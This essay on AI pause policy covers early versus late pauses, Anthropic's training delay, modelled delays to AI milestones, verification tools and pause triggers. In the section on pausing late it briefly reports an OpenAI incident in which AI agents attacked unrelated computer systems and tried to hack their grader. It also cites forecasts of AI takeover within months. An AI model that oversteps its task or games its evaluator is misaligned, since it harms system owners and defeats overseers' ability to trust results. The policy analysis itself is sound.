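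Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. On that view, stopping too soon is a smaller mistake than stopping too late.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that a driver who cannot see the edge should stop, and that slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 would not be enough. The comparison is fair if nobody can learn where the edge is by creeping forward, which his opponents dispute.

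### The case for pausing late

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

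He considers today's models far more informative. His example is an incident at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models became critically capable. He asks for slower progress but rejects a full stop. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are so large.

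Amodei is probably right that studying the models of 2023 would have taught researchers little about deceptive agents. But his argument applies only to research that needs advanced models. Governments could have used a pause at that time to learn how to track chips or to negotiate inspections, and having a more capable model to study would not have helped with either task.

A late pause also puts less goodwill at risk. If governments had imposed the six-month halt in 2023 and nothing alarming had come to light, opponents would have brought it up whenever anyone asked for another, though nobody knows how quickly public patience with pauses would run out. But waiting could be dangerous. Amodei worried in September that a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, and if he is right, there is little time left to wait.

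### What does a delay buy?

Both sides have to answer the objection that rivals will catch up. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses alone will therefore lose its lead within weeks or months, along with most of its influence over how others behave.

Progress may also rebound after a pause in training. Researchers keep improving methods and builders keep installing chips during the pause, so the next training run starts with better methods and more chips than it would have without the pause. The pause therefore delays the capability by less than it delays the run.

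Anthropic provided a test of this on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security guarding its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep up.

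Lifland estimated how long these measures would delay various milestones. Dewi Gould and J Bostock (2026) did a similar calculation for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, postponed six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks |
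| 14-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months |

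The six-week delay achieves little in the model because Anthropic continues its research during it. The two-week wait achieves more because it applies to every new AI model and slows the work that leads to the next one. But Gould and Bostock point out that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, so Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for.

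Lifland's figures for the milestones are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. If that model overestimates how much AI now contributes to AI research, it probably overestimates the effect of the waiting periods too.

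Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" and Lifland found it worth a few days, and both can be right. If a rival were three months behind, Anthropic would lose half its lead by waiting six weeks. The delay could be worthwhile even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Nobody can recover stolen weights, so it is useful to finish the security work before the weights exist. On that view, the delay should be judged in January by whether security and alignment have improved, and outsiders will need some way to find out. To allow this, Amodei plans to give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have, which Anthropic has begun to do.

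### Can a short pause extend itself?

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks a pause need not be long at first. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* he imagines the country leading in AI stopping frontier development for one month, which it could do alone and still keep its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders might decide they needed another month, and then several more. They would make each decision with the latest evidence and better AI advice than anyone has today, and nobody would first have to win the argument for a decades-long ban.

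A commenter on the post replied that people who want fast progress would see a slippery slope. If advocates say openly that a short pause may become a very long one, they make the short one harder to get, but hiding this would be dishonest. Another commenter noted that MacAskill had taken the idea from dictators who use a short spell in power to secure a longer one. A dictator wants to stay in power throughout, but the leaders in MacAskill's example would have to become more cautious during the month, and he does not fully explain why they would.

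Nuclear testing gives some support to both MacAskill and his critics. In 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year while talks went on. Britain and the Soviet Union stopped too, and the halt lasted nearly three years without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. In about two months it set off dozens of bombs, including the largest ever exploded, a series that must have taken time to prepare. The pause had lasted well beyond the planned year, but the countries still had not agreed on how to verify it when it ended, and progress on weapons rebounded.

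Anthropic's delay has a short first term and an option to renew, as MacAskill recommends. The pressure in January will come from competitors who did not stop.

### Building the means to pause first

People who disagree about when to pause AI can still agree to develop the tools a pause would need. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories add that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace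 frontier-wide progress", and ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop them.

The statement contains no request to pause, no trigger and no date, which helps explain how executives of competing companies could all sign it. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, commented that the tools have to exist "before we need them". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort must be international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

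Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments need largely the same equipment and rules whether they want to halt AI development, slow it down or steer it. The tools would include ways to locate chips, check what a data centre is running and inspect a rival's sites. Governments can therefore wait a little before choosing between an early and a late pause, but they need to start preparing now. As evidence that great powers can accept intrusive checks, he cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

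Preparation would let a government act on a later signal, but it does nothing about models that companies train while the tools are being developed. It could also replace pausing, since a company can support verification research indefinitely without giving anything up. To guard against this, a government could set deadlines for the tools, such as a working trial of chip inspection within a year.

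### Publishing as a step nobody can reverse

A pause can also apply to publishing knowledge. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the United States government first, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, which both companies now plan to adopt by the middle of 2027.

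A company can publish a withheld method later, but it can't undo publication. Whether to publish depends heavily on how hard the affected technology is to abandon. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so they lost only their own work. The weaknesses announced in December affect algorithms already in use, as Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed to The Record, and those algorithms will take much longer to replace.

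Even if the details are withheld, a third company may find weaknesses, since two have already done so separately. The announcement also revealed that there was something to find, much as the 1952 test showed that a hydrogen bomb would work. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which protects the most sensitive American networks, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Their statement announced tighter access and new safeguards but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy only delays their spread for an unknown time, and the delay is useful only if the people who run the affected systems replace them before it ends.

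### Which triggers would fire in time?

Whether a trigger fires before the chance to decline closes depends on what people hope to prevent. Barnett treats training a dangerous model as the irreversible step. Releasing the model is a second irreversible step, and a company can still avoid it after training.

| Trigger | In time to prevent training? | In time to prevent release? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned start of a large training run | Yes | Yes |
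| Growth in untracked chips | Yes, if anyone can measure it | Yes, if anyone can measure it |
| A company's forecast about its next models | Yes, if the forecast is right | Yes, if the forecast is right |
| Dangerous ability found in a finished model | No | Yes |
| Serious incident | No, for the model involved | Only if the model is still private |
| Published weights or methods | No | No |

Companies' safety frameworks have relied mostly on tests of finished models. These tests can keep a dangerous model off the market, but by the time a model fails, its weights exist and someone may steal them. Anthropic set a sixfold margin so that the tests would give warning before a dangerous model was trained, but this failed because nobody could measure the margin. Waiting for an incident is worse, since the incident may be the harm that the commitment was supposed to prevent.

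The start of a training run is easier to use, because the developer has to reserve chips and plan the date. But it doesn't show whether the model will be dangerous, and a rule that cancelled every large run would mostly stop harmless ones. A better rule would hold each run until the developer had met a stated standard of security and alignment. Anthropic adopted roughly this rule for itself in November. Someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the standard had been met. Developers could still avoid the rule by splitting a large run into smaller ones or improving a model after its main training.

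Lifland doubts that anyone can judge such standards reliably yet. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, a limit that would need no trigger because it would always apply. Inspectors would have to look inside the companies to enforce it, but they would count chips and hours rather than judge whether a model was dangerous.
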